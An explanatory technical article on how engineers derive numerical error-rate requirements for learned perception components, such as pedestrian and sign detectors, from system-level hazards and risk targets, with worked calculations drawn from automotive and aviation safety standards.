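# Deriving performance requirements for learned components from system hazards

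## From a hazard to a number on a detector

A performance requirement for a learned component is a numerical limit on how often, or how badly, the component may err. The component is a trained model plus the processing before and after it, which together perform one function, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. These requirements come from safety engineering, in which engineers start from the harm a whole car, aircraft or robot could do and work down to its parts. A hazard here is a state or behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order, in which engineers identify the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, devise mitigations, and then write safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software.

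Deriving a component requirement from a system hazard is routine for a brake valve, because the supplier knows roughly how often valves stick. It is harder for a neural network that detects pedestrians. Everyone expects the network to miss some pedestrians, and its developers score it with statistics that researchers devised to compare models. Those statistics were not designed to predict accidents, so somebody has to work out how the network's scores relate to accident risk.

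### One car, one pedestrian

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning systems, uses the example of a car with an automated braking system. The system consists of a learned pedestrian detector and a braking controller with fixed rules. The controller brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The safety requirement for the whole car is that it stops in time, and fails to do so no more often than a risk target allows. The risk target is the highest frequency of the harmful event that a regulator or manufacturer will accept.

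The next level down is the requirement on the perception component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, gives an example for a pedestrian crossing: when the car is 50 metres away, the object detection component shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position. The omission of any network or metric is deliberate, because a requirement at this level should hold whatever technology the engineers later choose.

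Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian 50 metres ahead becomes relevant. If the car needs one second to react and then slows at 5 metres per second squared, it covers about 33 metres before it stops. That leaves 17 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the pedestrian. This period, from when the pedestrian first becomes relevant until it is too late to act, is one encounter. A camera that delivers ten images a second supplies twelve images in that time. At 60 km/h, the same car needs 44 metres to stop, so the encounter is about a quarter as long and the detector gets three images.

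The last step is to restate the requirements, which refer to crossings and metres, in terms of the trained model's output, which is a set of rectangles in an image called bounding boxes. Hawkins and colleagues translate "correct position" into a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. A detector that never drew a box would satisfy this rule, so they also require the position to be right to within 5 pixels and the component to identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so in all the lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's pose.

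### Counting the errors

Developers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A true positive is a real pedestrian the detector finds, a false negative is one it misses, and a false positive is a detection that matches no real pedestrian. Recall is the share of real pedestrians found, and the false negative rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of detections that match a real pedestrian. Engineers also use the average number of false positives per image.

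Suppose 1,000 images contain 200 pedestrians, and the detector finds 180 of them and draws 30 boxes around nothing. Recall is 0.90, the false negative rate is 0.10, precision is 180/210 or 0.86, and there are 0.03 false positives per image. On a quiet road with 20 pedestrians in 1,000 images, the same detector finds 18 and again draws 30 spurious boxes. Precision drops to 0.38, although the detector is no worse. Whether a detector meets a precision requirement therefore depends partly on how many pedestrians are on the road.

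Recall has a different weakness, which is that missing a pedestrian in front of the bumper lowers it no more than missing one on a far pavement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that neither high nor low recall translates directly into safe or unsafe operation. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point with speed signs. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is a nuisance and misreading it as 70 is dangerous, but a plain error count gives both mistakes the same weight.

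All these figures hold only for the conditions represented in the test images. Engineers call the stated conditions in which a system should work (roads, speeds, weather, light) its operational design domain. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), on aviation, says the applicant should list these conditions and state the proportion in which each will occur. Without the proportions, nobody can compute an average error rate for real use.

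### Per image, per sequence, per encounter, per hour

Engineers can state a limit on missed pedestrians in any of four units.

| Unit | What counts as one trial | What the engineer must know to reach the next unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per image | One image with a pedestrian in it | How many detections the system demands before it acts, and whether misses cluster |
| Per image sequence | One run of successive images that the system judges together | How many such runs fit into an encounter |
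| Per encounter | One approach to one pedestrian | How many encounters an hour of driving brings |
| Per hour | One hour of driving | (none) |

Converting a number from one unit to another requires the entries in the right-hand column. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images, each encounter lasts twelve images, and the car brakes on a single detection. If misses are independent from image to image, the detector fails in all twelve with probability 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. If instead each miss has a cause that stays in view, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, the detector may miss one pedestrian in ten for the whole encounter. The false negative rate per image is 10% in both cases, but the rates per encounter differ by eleven orders of magnitude. Converting to failures per hour also requires the number of pedestrian encounters per hour, which may be a hundred times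 higher for a city taxi than for a motorway truck.

Limits on false alarms need the same care. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal version of AMLAS, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a stop sign detector and require that its probability of reporting a non-existent sign be below 1% in each frame. At ten frames a second, this allows up to 360 false detections an hour, so the requirement is sensible only if later processing discards nearly all of them.

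Paterson and colleagues' reasoning about missed signs is a good outline of the whole conversion. They start with the tolerable number of misses per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any single sign. They then consider how many frames show each sign and how many detections the decision software needs, and arrive at a requirement that the component detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. However, they give no values for the earlier quantities, so the 95% does little more than show the form of an answer. The requirement is also worded so loosely that an engineer who pooled the frames of all signs could pass a detector that missed one sign in twenty in every frame.

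*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a numerical example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a No Entry sign. The target for the whole alerting function is one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours. For the learned component, Pai converts this target into a 0.0002 chance of missing the sign per taxi operation, then into a rule that at least 6 of 12 images must show a detection, and finally into a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image. The per-image probability is 500 times the per-operation probability, but both serve the same safety objective.

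### Why ordinary software has no failure probability

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails because it contains mistakes. Each mistake causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur, so engineers call these failures systematic rather than random.

Aviation practice treats hardware and software differently. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower permitted probabilities for more severe failures, down to the order of one in a billion flight hours for catastrophes. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may instead rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.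 This work must be more rigorous when the possible effects are worse. Pai adds that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and that engineers have allocated numerical targets only to hardware. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the same pattern across industries, in which the risk determines a level and the level determines the rules that developers must follow.

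This approach has critics. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, rates an item by its "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade that rises as developers use more of the listed techniques. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, called the general idea "sort of right" and its execution "check-boxy" in a mailing-list message. Olwen (2020) was harsher in reply, and held that nobody can speak meaningfully of software reliability without a rigorous model of where the inputs come from. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that engineers check only random faults against the numerical target that standards set for a complete safety function, such as collision avoidance, even though systematic faults also contribute to the function's real failure rate.

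A level of rigour describes how developers worked. It suits software in which they can hope to find and remove every serious mistake, which they cannot hope to do for a learned component. The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and note that training examples replace the written specification a reviewer would use to look for mistakes. Because some errors will remain, the question is how many are acceptable. *Formal and Practical Elements* therefore assigns the learned function both a development level and a probability of failure, while noting that the European aviation regulator, EASA, considers an estimate of that probability necessary but insufficient.

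An obvious objection to giving a detector a failure probability is that a network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so it always returns the same answer for the same image. Its errors are as systematic as any software bug, so a "10% chance" of missing a pedestrian looks like a category mistake.

Pai replies that the probability lies in the inputs. Let P(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The value of e(x) is fixed for each input, not random. The probability of failure is then the sum of e(x) · P(x) over all inputs. Suppose a network misses every pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road and no one else. Its false negative rate is 2% where one pedestrian in fifty fits that description and 20% where one in five does. The rate therefore depends on both the network and its operational profile,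 which is how often each kind of input occurs in use.

This answers the objection, but the reasoning arguably applies too broadly. Particular inputs trigger bugs in ordinary software too, so the same sum would give a word processor a failure probability. Learned components differ in practice because their errors are common enough to count in a test and nobody expects to remove them all. The reply also makes every such failure probability depend on P(x), which Pai concedes may be unknown and may drift.

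### What AMLAS requires, and what is missing

Hawkins and colleagues start from a level of acceptable risk that the system's engineers have already set, based on an existing system, a standard or the views of stakeholders. The requirements on the model must always cover performance, measured by quantities such as recall, and robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. They must concern the outputs that the safety assessment has linked to a hazard, so a generic accuracy score is not enough. They can be less strict if the system has redundant sensors or a human supervisor. Developers must also validate the requirements, usually by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them.

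None of this yields a number by itself. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that developers can build and test against. A human driver fills the gap with judgement. When a network takes over perception, someone has to write that judgement down as requirements, and a complete list is very hard to formalise for an open world.

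The stop-sign example has a gap at its final step, where Paterson and colleagues combine their requirements on missed signs, phantom signs and position into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines precision and recall across the detector's confidence thresholds, and a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one sufficiently. But a car runs its detector at one threshold, and a high mean average precision does not guarantee any particular recall at that threshold. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single value is rarely enough, and say that the 0.90 still needs a justification showing that the three component requirements hold.

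Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed the literature for methods that would close the gap and found little. They concluded that the AMLAS guidance lacks detailed techniques for writing such requirements, judging them or demonstrating their traceability, the documented link from each requirement back to the hazard. Their verdict carries some weight because Hawkins is also the first author of that guidance. They found few concrete solutions for traceability anywhere, and no agreed formal definition of robustness. Even "pedestrian" is hard to specify, because people who label training images apply their own idea of the concept. In one experiment that the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their two sets of labels matched only 81% of the time. As Pai points out, the survey does not explain how to derive a requirement from a system's safety objectives either.

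Without a requirement derived from the hazard, teams can easily set a target based on development constraints instead. The National Academies describe designers who plot accuracy against the amount of training data and choose a target that balances the cost of data, the remaining error rate and the expense of handling errors elsewhere in the design. This is reasonable engineering, and the target can be tied to a hazard if the expense of handling errors elsewhere is worked out honestly. Otherwise the target is based only on what the team could afford. A target for average accuracy also hides where the errors fall, and the National Academies conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

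Engineers have still produced numerical requirements. Some divide a risk target among components and convert each share into an error rate per image, sometimes with different limits for different objects or regions of the scene. Others inject errors into a simulated vehicle until it fails, or measure how well people see and require the network to do as well. Published safety cases offer precedents, while accident reports, recalls and interviews with engineers show actual practice. Engineers still need to find a test that could confirm each number, however it was derived.

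## Calculations that divide a risk target among components

The most direct way to set a numerical requirement for a detector is division. Engineers take the rate of harm they will accept from the whole vehicle, estimate how often the vehicle depends on the detector and how often an error then leads to harm, and calculate how many errors they can allow. The inputs, starting with the accepted rate of harm, are much harder to check than the arithmetic.

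### Where the top number comes from

Civil aviation has the most settled figures. Its regulators permit a probability of about 10⁻³ per flight hour for a failure with a minor effect, such as slightly more work for the crew, 10⁻⁵ for a major effect, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The budget for the taxiing aircraft's sign detector starts from the 10⁻³ figure, which is more a guide than a requirement. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports quantitative targets only for major effects and worse.

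The target for catastrophic failures comes from accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to the aircraft's systems. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The records support the 10⁻⁷, but the hundred was a round number, so even this target depends partly on a convention for dividing the risk.

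Road vehicles have no such table. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as specified but not well enough for the situation, instead calls for an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that the developer will treat as reasonable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the principles that the standard offers for choosing one:

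- Reduce the risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- Add no significant risk to the natural death rate of the age group that has the lowest one (MEM).
- Be at least as safe as a comparable existing system (GAME or GAMAB).
- Prevent more harm than the system causes (positive risk balance).

These principles can lead to different numbers, and the ALARP principle gives no number until someone estimates what further risk reductions would cost.

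Most developers of automated driving compare the system with human drivers. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a target of 6.8×10⁻⁷ per hour, based on the US accident rate. The doctoral thesis that is the source of this figure also gives 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour for German motorways. Using the German figure would make every requirement derived from the target 4.5 times stricter. Yu and colleagues also seem unsure which principle they are applying. They introduce the figure as a comparison with human drivers but later attribute it to the MEM principle, which is based on a natural death rate rather than a road accident rate.

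ISO 21448 includes a worked example for automatic emergency braking, in which the hazard is that the car brakes without reason and the car behind runs into it. In the example, this unintended braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If a country's drivers cover 700 billion kilometres a year and have 350,000 rear-end collisions, the system may brake without reason at most once in 2 million kilometres, before any safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is too strict in one respect, because most unintended braking does not end in a collision, and too lenient in another, because the system cannot prevent every rear-end collision it is credited with preventing.

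A single accident rate also counts scratched paint and deaths together. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a separate budget for each class of consequence, from frightening a pedestrian up to killing one. Developers sort every possible incident into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, and estimate what share of each type ends in each consequence. For every class of consequence, the contributions from all incident types must add up to less than the budget. The permitted frequency of each incident type then becomes a safety goal for the vehicle.

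In Warg and colleagues' illustration, which uses invented figures, 30% of the slow collisions cause moderate injuries. Suppose that half of the faster ones do too, and that the norm allows one moderate injury per million hours. The developer could then use the full allowance by permitting either 2 slow and 0.8 fast collisions per million hours, or 1 slow and 1.4 fast.

The scheme has an advantage over the graded levels of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, because its frequency budget requires engineers to add up the components' failure rates. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability to get an integrity level from A to D, or "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. A safety goal at level A can pass that level on to thousands of software elements, and the standard does not require their combined failures to stay within what the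 goal allows. Warg and colleagues leave the size of the budget open, since they regard it as a matter for society, customers and the state of the art.

### The factor chain in ISO 21448

An acceptance criterion refers to harm, while a detector's errors occur several steps earlier. An annex to ISO 21448 connects the two with a product of four factors:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

A is the accepted rate of the harm, for example injuries per hour. The other terms are:

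- R, the rate of hazardous behaviour: how often the vehicle does the wrong thing, such as braking for nothing.
- P(E), exposure: the probability that, when it does so, the circumstances are such that harm could follow, for example because another car is close behind.
- P(C), lack of control: the probability that nobody, including the driver behind, can then avert the accident.
- P(S), severity: the probability that an accident nobody averted is at least as severe as the harm in question.

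Engineers know the accepted injury rate, A, and want the allowable failure rate, R, so they divide A by the three probabilities, each of which is conditional on the step before it. Suppose they accept 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour from unintended braking. Suppose also that another car is close behind 20% of the time, its driver fails to react in 10% of those cases, and 5% of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. The three probabilities multiply to 0.001, so the car may brake unintentionally up to 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. This limit is a thousand times higher than the accepted injury rate, and the difference depends entirely on the three estimated probabilities.

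Putze and colleagues found that the annex's conditional probabilities are incomplete, because the severity of a crash can depend on what the vehicle did wrong as well as on whether anyone could avert the crash. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several behaviours usually lead to the same harm. In their example, ice falling from a truck can injure the occupants of an automated car either because the car followed too closely or because it swerved badly. If four behaviours can cause the same injury and each receives the whole risk budget, the vehicle could meet every requirement and still reach four times its target. Putze and colleagues therefore replace the product with a sum over all known combinations of trigger, behaviour and event.

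The third fault is the most damaging for automated vehicles. The annex treats exposure, control and severity as known from field data and independent of the system. But an automated car's exposure depends on its own route planning, since routing it along motorways more often exposes it to more trucks. Warg and colleagues similarly argue that a car instructed to avoid uncomfortable braking will seldom need to brake hard, so designers cannot look up how often it will need to before they design it. The sum that Putze and colleagues propose corrects the algebra, but every probability in it still needs its own evidence.

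### One missed encounter in two million

For missed objects, a shorter calculation similar to the earlier one for stop signs is often enough. Betschinske and colleagues describe it as a trigger rate multiplied by a failure probability, here the rate of encounters times the probability of failing in one. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents a method for analysing errors in automated driving, uses the same approach to turn a limit on crashes into a limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour, given the conditions in which that behaviour could cause a crash.

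Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, the car has 2 relevant encounters per hour, and a missed encounter ends in a collision with probability 0.1, because the pedestrian usually steps back or another system intervenes. Then

10⁻⁷ ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻⁷

so the detector may miss one encounter in two million.

Because the calculation is a plain quotient, any error in an assumption passes straight through to the answer:

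| Encounters per hour | Chance that a miss ends in collision | Permitted misses per encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 1 | 5×10⁻⁹ |

Both assumed values are hard to estimate to within a factor of ten. The number of encounters may differ a hundredfold between a city taxi and a motorway truck. The chance that a miss ends in collision is even harder to estimate, because nobody can leave real pedestrians undetected to measure it. It also depends on the rest of the vehicle, and may be close to 1 for a driverless car with no second sensor. If both assumptions are too optimistic by a factor of ten, the requirement must be a hundred times stricter, as the last row of the table shows.

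Engineers can guard against part of this by using cautious estimates. Betschinske and colleagues explain that, for 95% confidence in the result, they can estimate each of the two quantities with 97.5% confidence and use the unfavourable end of each range, because the chance that either estimate is wrong is then at most 5%. If road counts give an estimate of 2 encounters per hour with an upper bound of 2.5, the permitted miss probability drops from 5×10⁻⁷ to 4×10⁻⁷. This method covers only sampling error. It does not correct for counts taken on the wrong roads or with an earlier version of the car that drove differently.

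The example also allocates the entire 10⁻⁷ to missed detections. Brake faults, planning errors and detections that come too late cause collisions too, and any part of the target allocated to them leaves less for missed detections.

### What the standards ask for in late 2026

These calculations are not compulsory for cars. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never requires developers to quantify risk. Its examples favour numerical criteria, but a developer may judge every risk qualitatively. In the initial evaluation, the developer only needs to determine whether severity and controllability are each zero.

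ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the road-vehicle standards to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800's recommended inputs for AI safety requirements: safety requirements already allocated to the AI system, a definition of the system's input space, desired properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered in operation. The list includes no formula for converting a risk target into an error rate.

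Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm demonstrate the process on a component that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is permitted. They require it to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter if each confidence score the component produces counts as a classification. At the minimum required rate of five scores a second, the component produces 180,000 scores in ten hours, and the 99% limit would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong.

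Abbaspour and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre as an example of a target for the whole system, which is 10⁻⁴ per hour at 100 km/h. The requirement allows one false classification in ten hours, or 0.1 per hour, so it meets the target only if fewer than one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event. They do not estimate that fraction. They propose to measure the resulting risk in tests and tighten the thresholds if it is too high. This is a sensible way to correct the thresholds, but it does not explain their starting values.

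Aviation has stricter rules for setting the top-level target. SAE's ARP4754A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79A, sets out how a hazard's severity determines both the probability target and the development rigour. The two bodies' joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to be used with this process, so the target still comes from the hazard assessment. EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

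The FAA sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), though the report is not FAA policy. It analyses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, using neural networks to estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images. Paul and colleagues rate both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, the class with the strictest requirements.

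The network's accuracy, however, is reported as a mean squared error, which is between 2.7 and 3.7 in morning, afternoon and overcast images and 15.7 at night. Comparing such a figure with a failure probability requires deciding how large an error counts as a failure and finding out how often errors that large occur, and an average gives little information about either. Paul and colleagues think existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems. The FAA and NASA are considering an alternative in which applicants argue from broad safety properties.

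### Fault trees and the underwater vehicle

When several components can cause or prevent the same hazard, engineers usually draw a fault tree. The event to avoid is at the top, and logic gates connect it to failures of individual components, called basic events, at the bottom. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above it, so small probabilities roughly add up. Under an AND gate, all the failures must coincide, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

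*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other assets. In simulated tests, the vehicle follows waypoints, recognises objects with a neural network, keeps a safe distance from them and then docks itself.

The analysis starts with the properties that the mission should have, such as a safe distance from every asset. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts then go through each data flow in the system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. For instance, a misclassification may cause the object detector to send a wrong value to the path planner, which could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance or a collision. The study also identifies possible mitigations, including acoustic guidance and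 a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

Causes and consequences in a HAZOP table have a many-to-many relationship, so the table does not convert neatly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out chains of events, such as the one from a misclassified asset through intermediate failures to the loss of safe distance. Each chain becomes a path in the fault tree, and engineers then decide which gate joins the events at each level.

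In a simplified tree with invented numbers, the operator accepts losing the safe distance in one mission in 10,000. This happens if either the classifier or the localisation software fails and the sonar, which should catch the problem, also fails. If the sonar fails in 1% of missions, one or both of the classifier and the localisation software may fail in 1% of missions. A better sonar that fails in 0.1% of missions would raise that allowance to 10%. Dong and colleagues recommend several rounds of such what-if calculations, together with retraining and changes to other components, until the engineers find the most practical set of probabilities that keeps the top event tolerable.

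Much of the benefit in this example comes from the AND gate and depends on the networks failing independently. The runway system has three cameras, each with its own network. If each network failed in one landing in 1,000, independently of the others, all three would fail together in one landing in a billion. But glare can blind several cameras at once, and networks trained on the same images may share weaknesses. If only one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would fail together in about one landing in 100,000, ten thousand times as often. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Berk and others that replaces the binomial model, which assumes independent sensor errors, with a beta-binomial model that allows for dependence, though engineers still have to measure how strong the dependence is.

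Dong and colleagues wanted to base the target at the top of the tree on the performance of human divers or of people steering remotely controlled vehicles, who do this work today. They could not settle on a figure because historical data on that performance may not exist, and they advise manufacturers and operators to start collecting it. Until then, engineers can use the method to divide a target but do not have one to start from. Cars are unusual because long-running statistics exist for the human drivers they would replace.

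### A Bayesian model, a collision model and Shapley values

Yu and colleagues carry the calculation further than most, from an accident rate down to a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). They assume that planning and actuation contribute negligible risk, because engineers can verify them thoroughly in simulation. They therefore assign the whole risk target of 6.8×10⁻⁷ per hour to perception.

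Yu and colleagues treat two kinds of perception error separately. For errors in an object's position or speed, they use a collision-severity model. The automated car keeps the minimum safe distance to the car ahead given by responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a published formula. For a car at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h, that distance is 109.4 metres. They then suppose the car ahead is closer than it appears and brakes hard, and compute the difference in speed at impact. They accept a difference of up to 50 km/h, which permits a position error of 17 metres and a speed error of about 10 km/h.

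Once the perception system meets these limits, the risk calculation ignores position and speed errors. This is generous, because the limits allow collisions at up to 50 km/h. That speed comes from earlier work, and a lower one would reduce the 17 metres.

For objects that the system misses altogether, they use what they call a Bayesian model, which divides the road ahead into eight bands of 25 metres. For each band, they simulate an automated car in recorded traffic, hide the car ahead from it for a given time, and count how often a collision follows. They then multiply each band's permitted miss rate by the chance that a miss there is dangerous, and the sum over all bands must not exceed the target. For misses that last one second, the limits are 5.08×10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 metres, 5.87×10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres, and 1.56×10⁻³ between 175 and 200 metres, which is about 300 times the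 nearest band's limit.

In the last step, Yu and colleagues divide the limit for the 25 to 50 metre band between camera and lidar using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose that improving the camera alone prevents 3 misses, improving the lidar alone prevents 1, and improving both prevents 6. The camera contributes 3 if engineers improve it first and 5 if they improve it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The lidar's is 2, and the two shares add up to 6.

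Yu and colleagues applied the method to a program that tracks vehicles by combining camera and lidar detections. They gradually replaced its inputs with correct ones, recorded how its output changed, and fitted a linear model whose coefficients are the Shapley values. The accuracy of the lidar's boxes had by far the largest effect on missed vehicles. They then searched for the least costly set of requirements and arrived at miss rates of at most 9.67% for the camera and 3.49% for the lidar, with box accuracies of 87.8% and 97.6%, respectively.

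Requirements derived from one hazard can allow a great deal of another. The permitted false positive rates here are high, at 74.45% for the camera and 68.34% for the lidar. Yu and colleagues left false positives out of the risk calculation because a car obeying the RSS rules runs little risk of collision when it reacts to an object that isn't there. Yet unintended braking is the hazard in ISO 21448's example.

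The final check does not support the claim that the requirements suffice. Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of inputs that met the requirements and report a miss rate of 1.38×10⁻⁴. They say this satisfies the limit of 5.87×10⁻⁶, but it is more than 20 times too high. Their raw counts give a lower rate that still exceeds the limit. They list 65 runs with one missed frame and 12 with two, which makes 89 misses, or a rate of 1.5×10⁻⁵ if every run covered all 5,793 frames.

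The units also differ, since the limit is per hour and the measured rate is per frame. At ten frames a second, 1.38×10⁻⁴ per frame is about five missed frames an hour. A single missed frame may do no harm, and the limit applies to misses that last a full second, so the experiment did not measure what the limit restricts.

The linear model is also unlikely to be accurate enough for this calculation. The tracker started with a miss rate of 0.048, and the model has to predict when improvements will reduce it to about 0.000006, which requires accuracy to roughly one part in ten thousand of the starting value. Putting the published requirements back into the published formula gives a miss rate of about 0.001, far above 0.000006. The Shapley values may well show which sensor needs attention first, but they cannot establish a limit this small.

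### Many splits fit the same target

The simplified tree for the underwater vehicle restricts only the sum of two failure rates, and the model of Yu and colleagues restricts only a weighted sum of eight. Infinitely many sets of numbers satisfy each constraint, so a supplier who receives one of these numbers could object that a different one would have worked just as well.

Different ways of dividing a risk target can produce very different limits, even when they meet the same target on the same data. Yu and colleagues choose the limits that minimise the total distance of test driving. Because the distance needed to demonstrate a limit is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, each band's limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the probability that a miss in that band is dangerous. If a miss is 100 times more likely to be dangerous in one band than in another, the first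 band's limit is 10 times stricter. If they had given each band an equal share of the risk, as the aviation regulators did with their hundred failure conditions, it would be 100 times stricter.

The objection is correct about the individual numbers, but engineers can still have good reasons for choosing one over another. One reason is the cost of testing. Another is practicality, which Dong and colleagues look for in their what-if rounds. There is little point in requiring a rate that no classifier can reach if engineers could buy a better sonar instead.

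Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, divide responsibility by capability in a similar way, but use the integrity levels of ISO 26262 instead of rates. In their system, delivery vans drive themselves around a depot, directed by fixed sensors and a central computer. They assign braking and speed limits to the van, which can handle them alone, and monitoring of the whole depot to the infrastructure. The required level for the fixed sensors rises from QM at low speed with people kept out to ASIL C at high speed with people walking about.

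Even a sensible division can contain wrong numbers. Pandey and colleagues require a van to stop if it loses contact with the infrastructure for more than three seconds. They reason that at 15 mph it covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It actually covers 20 metres, so the limit should be 1.5 seconds at most, and less once braking distance is included.

Shares can also be based on each component's marginal contribution, which the Shapley value measures. Marginal contribution shows where improvement has the most effect given the current state of the other components, so the shares would change with another tracker or a better camera. They are therefore more useful for deciding where to direct effort than as fixed requirements in a supplier's contract.

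These reasons justify choosing one split over others that also meet the target. They don't support the target itself or the estimates of exposure and control used in the tree. Each component's limit also still depends on the others. If the camera can't meet its limit, the engineers may move some of the lidar's budget to it, as long as the lidar then meets the stricter limit and they repeat the calculation.

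Two splits of a risk target can have the same total without being equally acceptable. Warg and colleagues give the example of a developer who finds collisions with children harder to prevent than collisions with adults, and so assigns all of the permitted deaths to children. Hardly anyone would accept this split, even if the total were far below that of human drivers. To rule it out, engineers have to set limits for separate groups of people as well as for the total.

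## Calculations that turn a missed encounter into a per-image error rate

A risk budget often ends in a limit on missed encounters, such as one in two million, but developers test a detector image by image. The system that warns pilots about No Entry signs is a useful example of how to convert that limit into a per-image error rate, because every step has a number. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues presented the case in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), and Pai reworked it a year later.

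A forward-facing camera on the taxiing aircraft takes images, and a neural network searches each one for a No Entry sign. A simple program then checks whether the network has detected a sign in enough images to confirm it. If so, a controller alerts the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

### Time for twelve images

The aircraft taxis at no more than 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react to an alert, the aircraft then slows at 6 metres per second squared, and the network must detect signs from 85 metres away. These four values determine how long the network has:

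- Distance covered while the pilot reacts: 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres
- Braking distance: 15.43² ÷ (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres
- Distance left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 metres
- Time left for detection: 18.9 ÷ 15.43 = 1.22 seconds

That is enough for 12 images at ten images a second, the minimum camera rate that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel set for an earlier sign classifier in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*.

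Reacting and braking use up 78% of the detection range, so a small increase in speed removes much of what is left:

| Taxi speed | Distance left | Time left | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 knots | 18.9 m | 1.22 s | 12 |
| 31 knots | 16.0 m | 1.00 s | 10 |
| 32 knots | 13.0 m | 0.79 s | 7 |
| 33 knots | 10.1 m | 0.59 s | 5 |
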